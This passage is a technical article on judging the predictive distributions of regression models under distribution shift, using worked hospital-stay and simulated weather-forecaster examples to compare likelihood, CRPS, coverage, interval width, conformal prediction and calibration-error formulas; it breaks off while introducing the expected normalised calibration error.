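# Evaluating predictive uncertainty under distribution shift: likelihood, accuracy, coverage and interval width

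## The four criteria and the kinds of shift

A regression model predicts a number, such as the days a patient will spend in hospital or the strength of a steel. Many also give a probability distribution over the possible outcomes, called the predictive distribution, which shows how uncertain the prediction is. The four main criteria for judging these distributions are the likelihood the model gave to what happened, the error of its single best prediction, the share of outcomes that fell inside its intervals (coverage), and the width of those intervals. A model can do well on one criterion and badly on another, especially under distribution shift, when people use it on data (the target) unlike the data it was trained and calibrated on (the source).

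### What one prediction contains

Suppose a model predicts a normal distribution for a pneumonia patient's length of stay, with mean 6 days and standard deviation 2 days. The mean is the point prediction. For every level p between 0 and 1, the distribution also has a quantile, the value that the outcome should fall at or below with probability p. In a normal distribution, each quantile is the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation: −1.645 for p = 0.05, zero for p = 0.5, and 1.645 for p = 0.95. The 5% quantile is therefore 2.7 days, the median 6 days and the 95% quantile 9.3 days. The central 90% interval runs from 2.7 to 9.3 days and leaves 5% of the probability on each side.

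A normal distribution is a crude model for hospital stays, which cannot be negative and sometimes last for weeks, but it gives every criterion a short formula.

### The formulas on four patients

The four patients below are invented. For patient i, the model predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, the 90% interval runs from $l_i$ to $u_i$, and the actual stay is $y_i$. All figures are in days except the squared error, which is in squared days, and the negative log likelihood (NLL).

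| Patient | Mean, s.d. | Actual stay | 90% interval | Squared error | NLL | Width | CRPS | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2 | 7 | 2.7 to 9.3 | 1 | 1.74 | 6.58 | 0.66 | 6.58 |
| B | 4, 1 | 3 | 2.4 to 5.6 | 1 | 1.42 | 3.29 | 0.60 | 3.29 |
| C | 10, 4 | 12 | 3.4 to 16.6 | 4 | 2.43 | 13.16 | 1.33 | 13.16 |
| D | 5, 1 | 8 | 3.4 to 6.6 | 9 | 5.42 | 3.29 | 2.44 | 30.39 |
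| Average | | | 3 of 4 inside | 3.75 | 2.75 | 6.58 | 1.26 | 13.36 |

The usual measure of point error is the root-mean-square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i-\mu_i)^2} = \sqrt{3.75} = 1.94 \text{ days}$$

The RMSE formula does not include $\sigma_i$, so RMSE ignores the model's stated uncertainty. If the model had stated a standard deviation of 3 days for patient D instead of 1, D's interval would have stretched from 0.1 to 9.9 days and contained the outcome, but the RMSE would still be 1.94. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) points out that two widely used benchmarks for models of tabular data, TabArena and TALENT, rely mainly on RMSE and its relative R². These benchmarks therefore do not assess the whole distributions that some of the models produce.

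The NLL does take the stated spread into account. It is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the actual outcome, and for normal distributions it comes to

$$\text{NLL} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma_i^2) + \frac{(y_i-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right) = 2.75$$

The first term increases with the width of the predicted distribution, and the second with the size of the error relative to that width. Patient D, whose outcome is three standard deviations from the prediction, accounts for almost half of the total. If the standard deviation for D were 3 days, D's contribution would drop from 5.42 to 2.52 and the average would drop to 2.03.

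A single NLL is hard to interpret because a density is a probability per unit of the outcome, so its value depends on the unit. The same forecasts of the same stays have an NLL of 2.75 in days, 5.93 in hours and −0.65 in thirty-day months. Changing the unit adds the same constant to every model's NLL, so differences between models on the same cases don't change, but NLLs from different datasets can't be meaningfully compared. Zero is also not the lowest possible NLL. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2025) gives the lowest expected value for a normal outcome as $\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, which is 2.11 when the true standard deviation $\sigma$ is 2 and negative when $\sigma$ is below about 0.24 units.

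Coverage is a count:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : l_i \le y_i \le u_i\} = \tfrac34 = 75\%$$

The nominal level is 90%. Coverage on four patients can never equal 90%, since each patient changes it by 25 percentage points; real evaluations need hundreds. Coverage also does not account for interval width. An interval from 0 to 100 days for every patient would have covered all four outcomes but been useless for planning beds. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), a study of equations that language models help to find, treats coverage alone as insufficient for this reason. Nor does coverage measure how far an outcome falls outside the interval, so a miss by an hour counts the same as a miss by a month.

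A single interval level can hide errors elsewhere in the distribution. If 10% of stays exceed the upper ends of the intervals and none fall below the lower ends, coverage is a perfect 90% while every interval sits too low. Quantile coverage error looks at several quantiles $\hat q_p$ separately. For m levels it is

$$\text{QCE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\#\{i : y_i \le \hat q_{p_j,i}\}}{n} - p_j\right|$$

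Chung, Neiswanger and colleagues (2021) call this formula the expected calibration error in *Beyond Pinball Loss*. In the example, none of the four patients' stays lies at or below the 10% quantile, one (B) lies below the median, and three lie below the 90% quantile. The gaps at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are therefore 0.10, 0.25 and 0.15, which average 0.17. The formula takes absolute values because positive and negative gaps can otherwise cancel, as Landsgesell and colleagues note for intervals. Names are not standard in this area. The similarly named quantile calibration error in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration of Data-Driven Regression* (2025) sorts cases into bins and checks squared standardised errors.

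Mean interval width is the simplest of the formulas:

$$\text{Width} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (u_i-l_i) = 6.58 \text{ days}$$

Interval width doesn't depend on $y_i$, so it can be computed before any outcome is observed. Halving every stated standard deviation reduces the width to 3.29 days, but on the four patients coverage drops to 50% and the NLL rises to 6.00. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) describe this distinction in terms that much of the field has adopted. Calibration is the statistical agreement between forecasts and observations and so depends on both, while sharpness is the concentration of the predictive distributions and depends only on the forecasts. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

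Two further scores combine these concerns in one number while keeping the outcome's own units. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the stated cumulative distribution F with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the actual outcome, and adds up the squared difference:

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\right)^2dx$$

For a normal distribution, with $z=(y-\mu)/\sigma$ and with $\Phi$ and $\varphi$ the standard normal distribution function and density, the integral becomes

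$$\sigma\left(z\,(2\Phi(z)-1)+2\varphi(z)-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt\pi}\right)$$

The mean CRPS over the four patients is 1.26 days. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, the CRPS equals the absolute error, so the two measures can be compared. The point predictions alone would have scored 1.75 days, so the stated spreads improve the score by about half a day.

The interval score, also called the Winkler score, applies when a model gives only an interval. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend it as a measure that addresses width as well as coverage. For a central interval at level $1-\alpha$ it is

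$$\text{IS} = (u-l)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(l-y,\,0)+\tfrac{2}{\alpha}\max(y-u,\,0)$$

At the 90% level, $\alpha$ is 0.1, so each day outside the interval adds a penalty of 20. Patient D stayed 1.36 days beyond the upper end, which adds 27.1 to the interval's width of 3.29. The average score over the four patients is 13.36 days.

One bad miss raises the NLL much more than the CRPS. If patient D had stayed 15 days instead of 8, the average CRPS would rise from 1.26 to 3.01, while the NLL would rise from 2.75 to 14.1, because the NLL of a normal forecast grows with the square of the standardised error. Gneiting and colleagues say the logarithmic score lacks robustness and offer the CRPS as a more robust alternative. A hospital that can tolerate one large error may not want a single patient to determine which model it buys, but someone who is most worried about confident misses has reason to keep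 the NLL.

### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty S(P, y) to a stated distribution P once the outcome y is known. Write S(P, Q) for its expected value when outcomes really come from the distribution Q. The rule is proper if

$$S(Q,Q)\le S(P,Q)\quad\text{for every } P \text{ and } Q$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only for P = Q. In Gneiting and Raftery's account, a forecaster who faces a strictly proper rule has no incentive to state anything other than an honest belief. The NLL and the CRPS are strictly proper. Squared error is proper but not strictly so, as Fishkov and colleagues record, since every distribution with the right mean achieves the same expected value whatever its spread. The interval score is proper for central intervals, which is why *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) uses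 it and reads coverage beside width.

A forecaster can, however, bring coverage close to its nominal level with intervals that contain no information about individual patients. For example, the forecaster could choose nine in ten patients at random, give each of them an interval from 0 to 1,000 days, and give everyone else an interval from −2 to −1 days. Over many patients, coverage would be almost exactly 90%.

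That the true distribution minimises expected NLL follows from one inequality, $\log t \le t-1$. Let q be the true density and p the stated one. Then

$$\int q\log\frac{p}{q}\;\le\;\int q\left(\frac{p}{q}-1\right)\;\le\;1-1\;=\;0$$

so the expected value of $-\log p$ can never be lower than that of $-\log q$. For normal distributions the cost of being wrong is explicit. If the truth has mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, the expected NLL of a forecast with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ is

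$$\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)+\frac{\sigma_0^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

This formula also shows that forecasts with very different errors can have the same NLL. If the true mean is 6 days and the true standard deviation is 2, a forecast with the right mean and half the right standard deviation has an expected NLL of 2.92. So does a forecast with the right standard deviation and a mean about 2.5 days off. A hospital would fix these two models in quite different ways, but it could not tell from the NLL which fix was needed. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* (2025), a study of how radio signals weaken between transmitter and receiver, criticizes NLL for the same reason and therefore reports RMSE, coverage and interval width separately.

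Propriety puts the true distribution in first place. It is silent about second place. Keep the truth at mean 6 and standard deviation 2, and compare three forecasts that all have the right mean:

| Stated s.d. | Expected NLL | Expected CRPS (days) | Width of 90% interval (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (too narrow) | 2.92 | 1.22 | 3.29 |
| 2 (true) | 2.11 | 1.13 | 6.58 |
| 4 (too wide) | 2.43 | 1.31 | 13.16 |

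NLL and CRPS both rank the true forecast first, but NLL ranks the wide forecast above the narrow one and CRPS does the reverse. These rankings are based on expected scores, so more data would not remove the disagreement. Hailiang Du's *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes a similar comparison with a standard normal truth and finds that strictly proper scores disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better. The logarithmic score favours the one with the wider forecast. In their review of the theory, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) consider such disagreement unavoidable and conclude that the score has to suit the application.

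In practice, no model predicts the true distribution exactly, so every real comparison is between imperfect models. Shift widens the gap between a model's predictions and the truth, because the predictions are judged against the target distribution. A model that matched the source distribution exactly can be wrong on the target even though its parameters haven't changed.

### Covariate, conditional and institutional shift

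Here x denotes the inputs (age, diagnosis, blood results) and y the length of stay. Under covariate shift, the distribution of x differs between source and target, but the distribution of y given x is the same in both. For example, if a hospital's catchment area gains several retirement homes, its patients will be older than before, but the distribution of length of stay for an 80-year-old with pneumonia will not change.

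Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of y given x. Suppose the hospital starts a home nursing programme and discharges everyone two days earlier, while the mix of arriving patients stays the same. For the patient type whose stay the model predicts with a mean of 6 days and a standard deviation of 2, the true mean is now 4. The 90% interval still runs from 2.7 to 9.3 days, so its width is unchanged, but it now covers only 74% of stays. The typical error rises from 2 to 2.8 days and the expected NLL from 2.11 to 2.61.

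Institutional shift occurs when a different institution produces the data, as when a model trained at one hospital is used at another. The second hospital may treat older patients, which is covariate shift, and may discharge them under different rules, which is conditional shift. It may also count the day of admission as day one where the first hospital counted it as day zero, which makes every recorded stay one day longer without any change in treatment.

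An analyst can detect covariate shift from the inputs alone, before any patient has gone home, by comparing the admission records of the two periods or hospitals or by training a classifier to tell them apart. Conditional shift does not show up in the inputs, so these checks would miss the early-discharge programme described above. The analyst would need recorded lengths of stay to detect it. When the hospital changes, the analyst can see from the inputs that the patients differ but not that the discharge rules do, so similar inputs are weak evidence that the model will work.

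Once outcomes are observed, it is easier to detect a problem than to identify it. *SteelAgent* (2026), a system for predicting the properties of steels, proposes a rolling estimate of coverage as an alarm, but notes that coverage alone does not identify the type of shift. Users also cannot count on the model's stated uncertainty to rise when conditions change. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) observe in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that whether it rises depends on the method, since most procedures are calibrated only for data drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

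### Exchangeability and split conformal prediction

One family of methods guarantees coverage, and its main assumption is exchangeability. A set of cases is exchangeable if its joint probability does not depend on the order of the cases. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but patients from before and after the start of an early-discharge programme are not, because swapping a patient from before with one from after changes the joint probability.

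Split conformal prediction turns exchangeability into intervals. MathWorks' *Uncertainty Estimation for Regression*, a page of software documentation, describes a common version that uses absolute errors:

1. Divide the source data in two. Fit the model on one part and keep the other, the calibration data, away from it.
2. Compute the absolute error of the point prediction for each of the n calibration cases, and sort these errors.
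3. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the k-th smallest error, where k is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up.
4. For a new case, state the point prediction plus or minus that error.

Suppose nine calibration patients have absolute errors of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1, 1.4, 1.9, 2.3, 3.0 and 4.2 days, and the hospital wants 80% intervals. Then k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the margin is the eighth smallest error, 3.0 days. A new patient with a predicted stay of 6 days gets the interval from 3 to 9 days. For 90% intervals, k would be 9 and the margin 4.2 days. With only eight calibration patients, no finite 90% interval would exist.

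The guarantee comes from ranking the errors. If the new patient is exchangeable with the nine, the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined order. It lies within the margin if it takes one of the first eight places, which has probability 8 in 10. This does not require a normal distribution or even a good model, since a bad model just gets a wide margin. The probability is an average over the choice of calibration patients. With only nine of them, the true coverage of a particular hospital's margin varies around 80% with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Larger calibration sets reduce this variation.

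The step about ranks fails under shift. Suppose the model's errors at a second hospital are twice as large: 0.4, 1.0, 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.8, 4.6, 6.0 and 8.4 days. Large errors are now more common, so a new error is no longer equally likely to take each place among the first hospital's errors. The margin from the first hospital is still 3.0 days, and it now covers five of the nine errors, or 56%. *MediPFN* (2026), a paper on estimating how much of a treatment's effect runs through an intermediate variable, bounds this loss of coverage. One term in the bound comes from the calibration rank, and another measures the discrepancy between the error distributions in calibration and target. Adding calibration cases brings coverage to its nominal level only if that discrepancy also goes to zero.

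Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only for marginal coverage, the share of all patients whose outcomes fall inside their intervals. Conditional coverage would mean 90% coverage among patients with each particular set of inputs. Haußmann and colleagues call it a much stronger requirement that is typically unattainable without further assumptions. The version with absolute errors gives every patient an interval of the same width, which is too wide for a routine appendectomy and too narrow for a stroke. Quantiles have the same weakness. *Composite Quantile Regression With XGBoost Using the Novel Arctan Pinball Loss* (2024) notes that their calibration error can be low when they are correct only on average. It gives the example of the overall distribution of past outcomes, which is fairly well calibrated but ignores the inputs.

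Marginal coverage can therefore fall even under the mildest kind of shift. Suppose a model's intervals cover 95% of patients under 75 and 70% of older ones. In a source population with 20% older patients, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, the nominal level. In a target population with 60% older patients, it is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%, even though the distribution of stays and the coverage within each group are unchanged. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by upweighting calibration cases that resemble the target, but it assumes that the outcome's distribution given the inputs is the same in both populations, which cannot be confirmed from the inputs alone.

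## Four weather forecasters with equal coverage

Forecasters can have equal coverage and still differ greatly in quality, even without distribution shift. Gneiting and colleagues showed this by simulating four weather forecasters.

Each day, nature draws a number μ from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This number describes the current state of the atmosphere and sums up everything anyone could know in advance. Nature then draws the outcome y from N(μ, 1). One can think of y as tomorrow's temperature, in degrees above or below the seasonal average. The forecasters differ in how they use μ:

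- The ideal forecaster observes μ and states N(μ, 1), which is the true distribution.
- The climatological forecaster ignores μ and states N(0, 2) every day. This is the long-run distribution of outcomes, with a variance of 1 from μ and another 1 from the draw around it.
- The unfocused forecaster observes μ but also tosses a coin to set τ to +1 or −1, and states an equal mixture of N(μ, 1) and N(μ + τ, 1).
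- Hamill's forecaster, based on an example that Hamill published in 2001, passes the task to one of three students at random. One student states N(μ + ½, 1), another N(μ − ½, 1), and the third N(μ, 1.69).

The table gives the results over 10,000 days. The log score is another name for the NLL. The RMSE column was added for this report and is calculated from the forecasters' definitions.

| Forecaster | Coverage of 90% intervals | Mean width | Log score | CRPS | RMSE |
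|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 90.0% | 3.29 | 1.41 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Hamill's | 89.5% | 3.62 | 1.52 | 0.61 | 1.08 |
| Unfocused | 90.1% | 3.68 | 1.53 | 0.63 | 1.12 |
| Climatological | 90.7% | 4.65 | 1.75 | 0.78 | 1.41 |

With 10,000 days, chance alone moves coverage by about 0.3 percentage points, so coverage hardly distinguishes the four forecasters. If anything, the climatological forecaster, whose intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, is slightly ahead. The other columns all rank the forecasters in the same order, although two proper scores can disagree.

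### How the errors cancel

Coverage checks one interval, while the probability integral transform (PIT) checks the whole distribution. The PIT is the value of the stated cumulative distribution function at the actual outcome, F(y). If the forecaster states N(0, 1) and the outcome is 1, the PIT is 0.84, because the forecaster gave 84% probability to outcomes of 1 or less. When the stated distributions are the true ones, the PITs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A U-shaped histogram of PITs often indicates distributions that are too narrow, a hump distributions that are too wide, and a slope bias. The coverage of the central 90% interval is the share of PITs between 0.05 and 0.95, so uniform PITs guarantee the right coverage at every level.

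All four forecasters produce essentially flat PIT histograms. For Hamill's forecaster, the long-run share of PIT values below any level p differs from p by at most 0.0032.

The flatness comes from averaging over days when the forecasts are wrong in different ways. When the unfocused forecaster's coin gives τ = +1, the interval is half a degree too high, so 9% of outcomes fall below it and 1% above. When τ = −1, the percentages swap. Hamill's two biased students each cover 86% of outcomes and the third covers 97%, which averages to 89.4%. The climatological forecaster covers 98% of outcomes on days when μ is 0, but only 63% when μ is 2.

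Some of these faults show up in other checks. Gneiting and colleagues distinguish three modes of calibration:

- Probabilistic calibration means that the PITs are uniform in the long run.
- Marginal calibration means that the average of all the stated distributions matches the overall distribution of outcomes.
- Exceedance calibration works with fixed thresholds. For a threshold x, take the stated probability F(x) and find the quantile of the true distribution at that probability. These quantiles must average to x.

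The three kinds of calibration are logically independent, and Gneiting and colleagues give an example of every combination. The ideal forecaster has all three. The climatological forecaster lacks only exceedance calibration, which has no obvious version for real data because it requires the true distribution. The unfocused forecaster has only probabilistic calibration. The average of its forecast distributions has a variance of 2.5, while the outcomes have a variance of 2, so a check of marginal calibration detects the fault. A check on extreme outcomes also detects it, according to *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024). Hamill's forecaster strictly has none of the three, but it comes very close to probabilistic calibration.

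### The log scores by hand

The ideal forecaster states a variance of 1, so the penalty for an outcome y is

$$-\log f(y)=\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12(y-\mu)^2$$

The squared error $(y-\mu)^2$ averages 1, which gives an expected score of $\tfrac12\log(2\pi)+\tfrac12=1.419$. The climatological forecaster states a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, so the penalty is

$$-\log f(y)=\tfrac12\log(4\pi)+\tfrac14y^2$$

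Here $y^2$ averages 2, and the expected score is $\tfrac12\log(4\pi)+\tfrac12=1.766$. The simulated values of 1.41 and 1.75 are slightly lower because of sampling error. The gap between the two expected scores is

$$\tfrac12\log(4\pi)-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)=\tfrac12\log 2=0.347$$

The error terms cancel because each forecaster states the right spread for its own errors. The remaining difference is ½ log 2, the logarithm of √2, because the climatological distribution is √2 times as wide as the ideal forecaster's. The expected CRPS differs by the same ratio. For a normal forecast with the right mean and spread, it equals the standard deviation divided by √π, which is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster and 0.80 for the climatological one.

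### Maximising sharpness subject to calibration

Gneiting and colleagues' rule is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. They criticise earlier comparisons of forecasting methods for using only point errors and PITs, and recommend routinely assessing sharpness, especially when ranking methods.

Their test on real data compared three methods for forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at a wind farm on the border of Oregon and Washington. Over 5,136 forecasts, the methods' 90% intervals covered 89.2%, 90.4% and 88.4% of outcomes. The third method, which uses measurements from nearby weather towers, had the lowest coverage but also the narrowest intervals, averaging 5.31 metres per second against 7.51 for the first method and 6.55 for the second. It also had the best CRPS (0.97 against 1.20 and 1.12). The second method's coverage was closest to 90%, but its 50% intervals covered 55.6%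 of outcomes.

The rule rests on the sharpness principle, a conjecture that following the rule is equivalent to finding the ideal forecast. The conjecture is deliberately loose, because its truth depends on what "calibration" means. A weak version is that no calibrated forecaster can be sharper than the ideal one. The paper gives counterexamples to this version for each of the three modes of calibration taken alone.

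In a numerical version of their counterexample for probabilistic calibration, volatile days, with outcomes from N(0, 16), alternate with calm days, with outcomes from N(0, 1). A forecaster states an equal mixture of N(0, 16) and N(0, 4) on volatile days, and an equal mixture of N(0, 4) and N(0, 1) on calm days. Over the two kinds of day together, the PITs are exactly uniform and the 90% intervals cover 90% of outcomes. But the average stated variance is 6.25, compared with a true average of 8.5, and the intervals have an average width of 7.8, compared with 8.2 for the ideal forecaster. The forecaster is overconfident on volatile days, when coverage is 81%, and underconfident on calm days, when coverage is 99%. Someone who chose the sharpest forecaster with good overall coverage would therefore prefer this one to the ideal forecaster.

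Which forecaster is sharper can also depend on how one measures sharpness. In an example from *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts* (2011), outcomes are always uniform between 0 and 1. One day a forecaster puts half the probability on the lowest third of the range and half on the rest, and the next day gives the mirror image of that forecast. The PITs are again uniform. This forecaster is sharper than the ideal one by entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, but less sharp by variance, and their 90% intervals are equally wide. *A Measure of Predictive Sharpness for Probabilistic Models* (Syrjänen, 2025) reviews such conflicts and proposes another measure, based on how unequally a forecast spreads its probability.

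Gneiting and colleagues left open whether a forecaster who is not climatological could have both probabilistic and marginal calibration and still be sharper than the ideal one. Gneiting and Resin (2021), in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*, later constructed a forecaster with both properties for a different purpose. That forecaster's distributions have a bounded range once μ is known. They are sharper than the true ones by average variance (0.71 compared with 0.74) but less sharp by entropy.

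Tsyplakov (2011), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, replied that the conjecture is true under a stronger condition, auto-calibration. A forecaster is auto-calibrated if, on the days when the forecaster states a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The forecaster with volatile and calm days fails this test because the outcomes have a variance of 16 on the days when the stated variance is 10.

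The proof uses S(P, Q), defined earlier as the expected penalty of a forecast P when outcomes follow Q. On the days when an auto-calibrated forecaster states F, outcomes follow F, so the expected penalty is S(F, F). S(F, F) depends only on the forecast and measures its lack of sharpness; for the log score, it is the entropy of F. An auto-calibrated forecaster's average penalty is therefore the average lack of sharpness of their forecasts. Since the ideal forecaster has the lowest expected penalty under any proper score, they are also the sharpest of the auto-calibrated forecasters. This result holds only when sharpness is measured by the score's own S(F, F), so it does not guarantee that the ideal forecaster has the narrowest 90% intervals.

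The ideal and climatological forecasters are both auto-calibrated. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, describe each as ideal relative to the information it uses, though the climatological forecaster uses none. They also show that no information set makes the unfocused forecaster ideal.

Tsyplakov doubted that the principle has much practical use, because real forecasters may be unable to achieve perfect auto-calibration and a proper score already balances calibration against sharpness. Pohle (2020), in *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, adds that forecasters may often have to trade one for the other. A rule that ranks only perfectly calibrated forecasters cannot be used to decide how much miscalibration to accept for a gain in sharpness.

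### Splitting a score into calibration and information

A proper score does put a price on that trade, and it can be split to show what each side contributes. Let $Q_F$ be the distribution of outcomes on the days when a forecaster states F, and $\bar Q$ the distribution of outcomes over all days. The expected score on days with forecast F is $S(F,Q_F)$. If the forecaster had stated $Q_F$ instead, it would have been $S(Q_F,Q_F)$, and the difference is the cost of miscalibration. Comparing $S(Q_F,Q_F)$ in turn with the score of someone who always states $\bar Q$ gives the value of the information in the forecasts:

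$$\mathbb E[S(F,Q_F)]=\underbrace{S(\bar Q,\bar Q)}_{\text{uncertainty}}-\underbrace{\mathbb E[S(\bar Q,Q_F)-S(Q_F,Q_F)]}_{\text{information}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E[S(F,Q_F)-S(Q_F,Q_F)]}_{\text{miscalibration}}$$

The first term is the same for every forecaster. The other two terms are never negative, because under a proper score no forecast has a better expected score than $Q_F$ when outcomes follow $Q_F$. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved this for outcomes that take finitely many values and called the information term resolution. Pohle gives a general version that includes continuous outcomes and applies it to the ideal and climatological forecasters. For the other two forecasters, numerical integration gives the values below, all for the log score.

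| Forecaster | Uncertainty | Information | Miscalibration | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0 | 1.42 |
| Hamill's | 1.77 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 1.52 |
| Unfocused | 1.77 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 1.53 |
| Climatological | 1.77 | 0 | 0 | 1.77 |

The ideal forecaster's information accounts for the whole ½ log 2 gap calculated above. The climatological forecaster makes no systematic mistakes but provides no information about any particular day.

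The unfocused forecaster observes μ perfectly, yet loses more through missing information (0.09) than through miscalibration (0.02), because a reader can't recover μ from the stated mixture. A mixture of N(0, 1) and N(1, 1) can arise when μ is 0 and τ is +1 or when μ is 1 and τ is −1. Hamill's forecaster is less well calibrated but reveals more about μ, since a reader who sees the third student's larger variance knows that the stated mean is exactly μ.

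The split indicates what kind of repair would help. Pohle includes a forecaster who reverses the sign of the mean and states N(−μ, 1). The log score is a poor 3.42, but the information term is 0.35, the same as the ideal forecaster's, and the miscalibration term is 2. Reversing the sign of the stated mean would remove all the miscalibration. Recalibration wouldn't help the climatological forecaster, because it can correct systematic mistakes but can't add information the forecasts lack.

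On real data, the split is harder to calculate. If every stated distribution is different, each is paired with only one outcome, and the estimate of $Q_F$ puts all its probability on that outcome. The recalibrated forecast then looks perfect, and the formula counts the whole score as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023) avoid this problem in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* by assuming that outcomes tend to be higher when the forecast distribution is higher, which lets them pool similar forecasts.

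### When the weather changes

The simulation has no distribution shift. To add one, suppose the climate warms, so that μ comes from N(1, 1) instead of N(0, 1). Outcomes still come from N(μ, 1), so this is a covariate shift. The ideal forecaster's errors don't depend on the distribution of μ, so its coverage stays at 90% and its expected log score at 1.42.

The climatological forecaster still states N(0, 2), with a 90% interval from −2.33 to 2.33, but outcomes now follow N(1, 2). Coverage is

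$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{2.33-1}{\sqrt2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{-2.33-1}{\sqrt2}\right)=0.826-0.009=0.82$$

About 17% of outcomes now lie above the interval and 1% below it. The expected log score rises from 1.77 to 2.02, and all of the increase is due to miscalibration. If the average of μ had risen by 2 degrees instead of 1, coverage would be 59%.

The unfocused forecaster and Hamill's forecaster keep their coverage and their scores, because their errors don't depend on μ either. Both were miscalibrated on the source, while the climatological forecaster, whose coverage falls, was perfectly auto-calibrated there. Auto-calibration groups days only by the stated distribution, and the climatological forecaster states the same one every day. Its weakness was visible on the source only when the days were grouped by μ. Its coverage was 98% at μ = 0 but 63% at μ = 2, and the warmer climate has more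 days near μ = 2.

The ideal forecaster is not safe under every shift. Suppose the weather stays as it was, but the instrument that measures μ starts to read one degree too high. The forecaster now states N(μ + 1, 1). This is a conditional shift, since the same reading now goes with a colder outcome, and here the climatological forecaster does better:

| Setting | Ideal: coverage | Climatological: coverage | Ideal: log score | Climatological: log score |
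|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 90% | 90% | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| Climate one degree warmer | 90% | 82% | 1.42 | 2.02 |
| Instrument reads one degree high | 74% | 90% | 1.92 | 1.77 |

Both forecasters had 90% coverage on the source, so coverage there could not show which one would fail. The instrument readings would not have helped either, because they follow N(1, 1) in both new settings.

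## Coverage-error formulas compared on 26 datasets

Coverage at one level could not distinguish the four weather forecasters. Several research groups have proposed formulas that check coverage at more levels, or within separate groups of cases, and combine the gaps between nominal and actual coverage into one number. The formulas' names are easy to confuse, and two formulas are even both called "quantile calibration error". A forecast can do well on one formula and badly on another with a similar name.

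### What each formula measures

Let $\hat p_j$ be the share of outcomes at or below the predicted $p_j$-quantile, and $\hat c_j$ the share inside the central interval with nominal level $c_j$. Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018), in *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, add up squared gaps for single quantiles:

$$\text{Calibration score}=\sum_{j=1}^{m}w_j\,(p_j-\hat p_j)^2$$

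In their experiments, every weight $w_j$ is 1. The score is a sum, so it grows with the number of levels. The quantile coverage error, defined earlier, averages absolute gaps instead.

Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, replace the quantiles with central intervals:

$$\text{Interval coverage error}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}|\hat c_j-c_j|$$

They call this the quantile calibration error, although it contains no single quantiles. The expected coverage probability error, from Cui, Hu and Zhu's *Calibrated Reliable Regression using Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2020), is the same average under another name. This average does not measure point error. On bike-sharing data, one of that paper's baselines had a lower coverage error than an ensemble of networks (0.027 against 0.038) but a 40% higher RMSE.

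Seligmann and colleagues also use a signed version, which averages $\hat c_j-c_j$ without taking absolute values. It is negative when the intervals cover too little (overconfidence) and positive when they cover too much (underconfidence). Because opposite errors can cancel, Seligmann and colleagues always report both versions. In their experiments the two usually had nearly the same size, because most models were overconfident almost everywhere or underconfident almost everywhere.

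The other "quantile calibration error" comes from Küppers, Schneider and Haselhoff (2022), in *Parametric and Multivariate Uncertainty Calibration for Regression and Object Detection*. They sort cases into bins by predicted spread and compute the coverage $\hat c_b$ of each bin b separately:

$$\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,|\hat c_b-c|$$

The "quantile" in their name refers to the squared standardised error, so for a single outcome this formula also measures the coverage of central intervals. Suppose a model's 90% intervals cover 82% of the cases with a small predicted spread and 98% of an equal number with a large predicted spread. Overall coverage is 90% and the interval coverage error at that level is zero, but the binned error is 0.08.

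The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) uses similar bins but compares the size of the errors with the size of the stated uncertainty:

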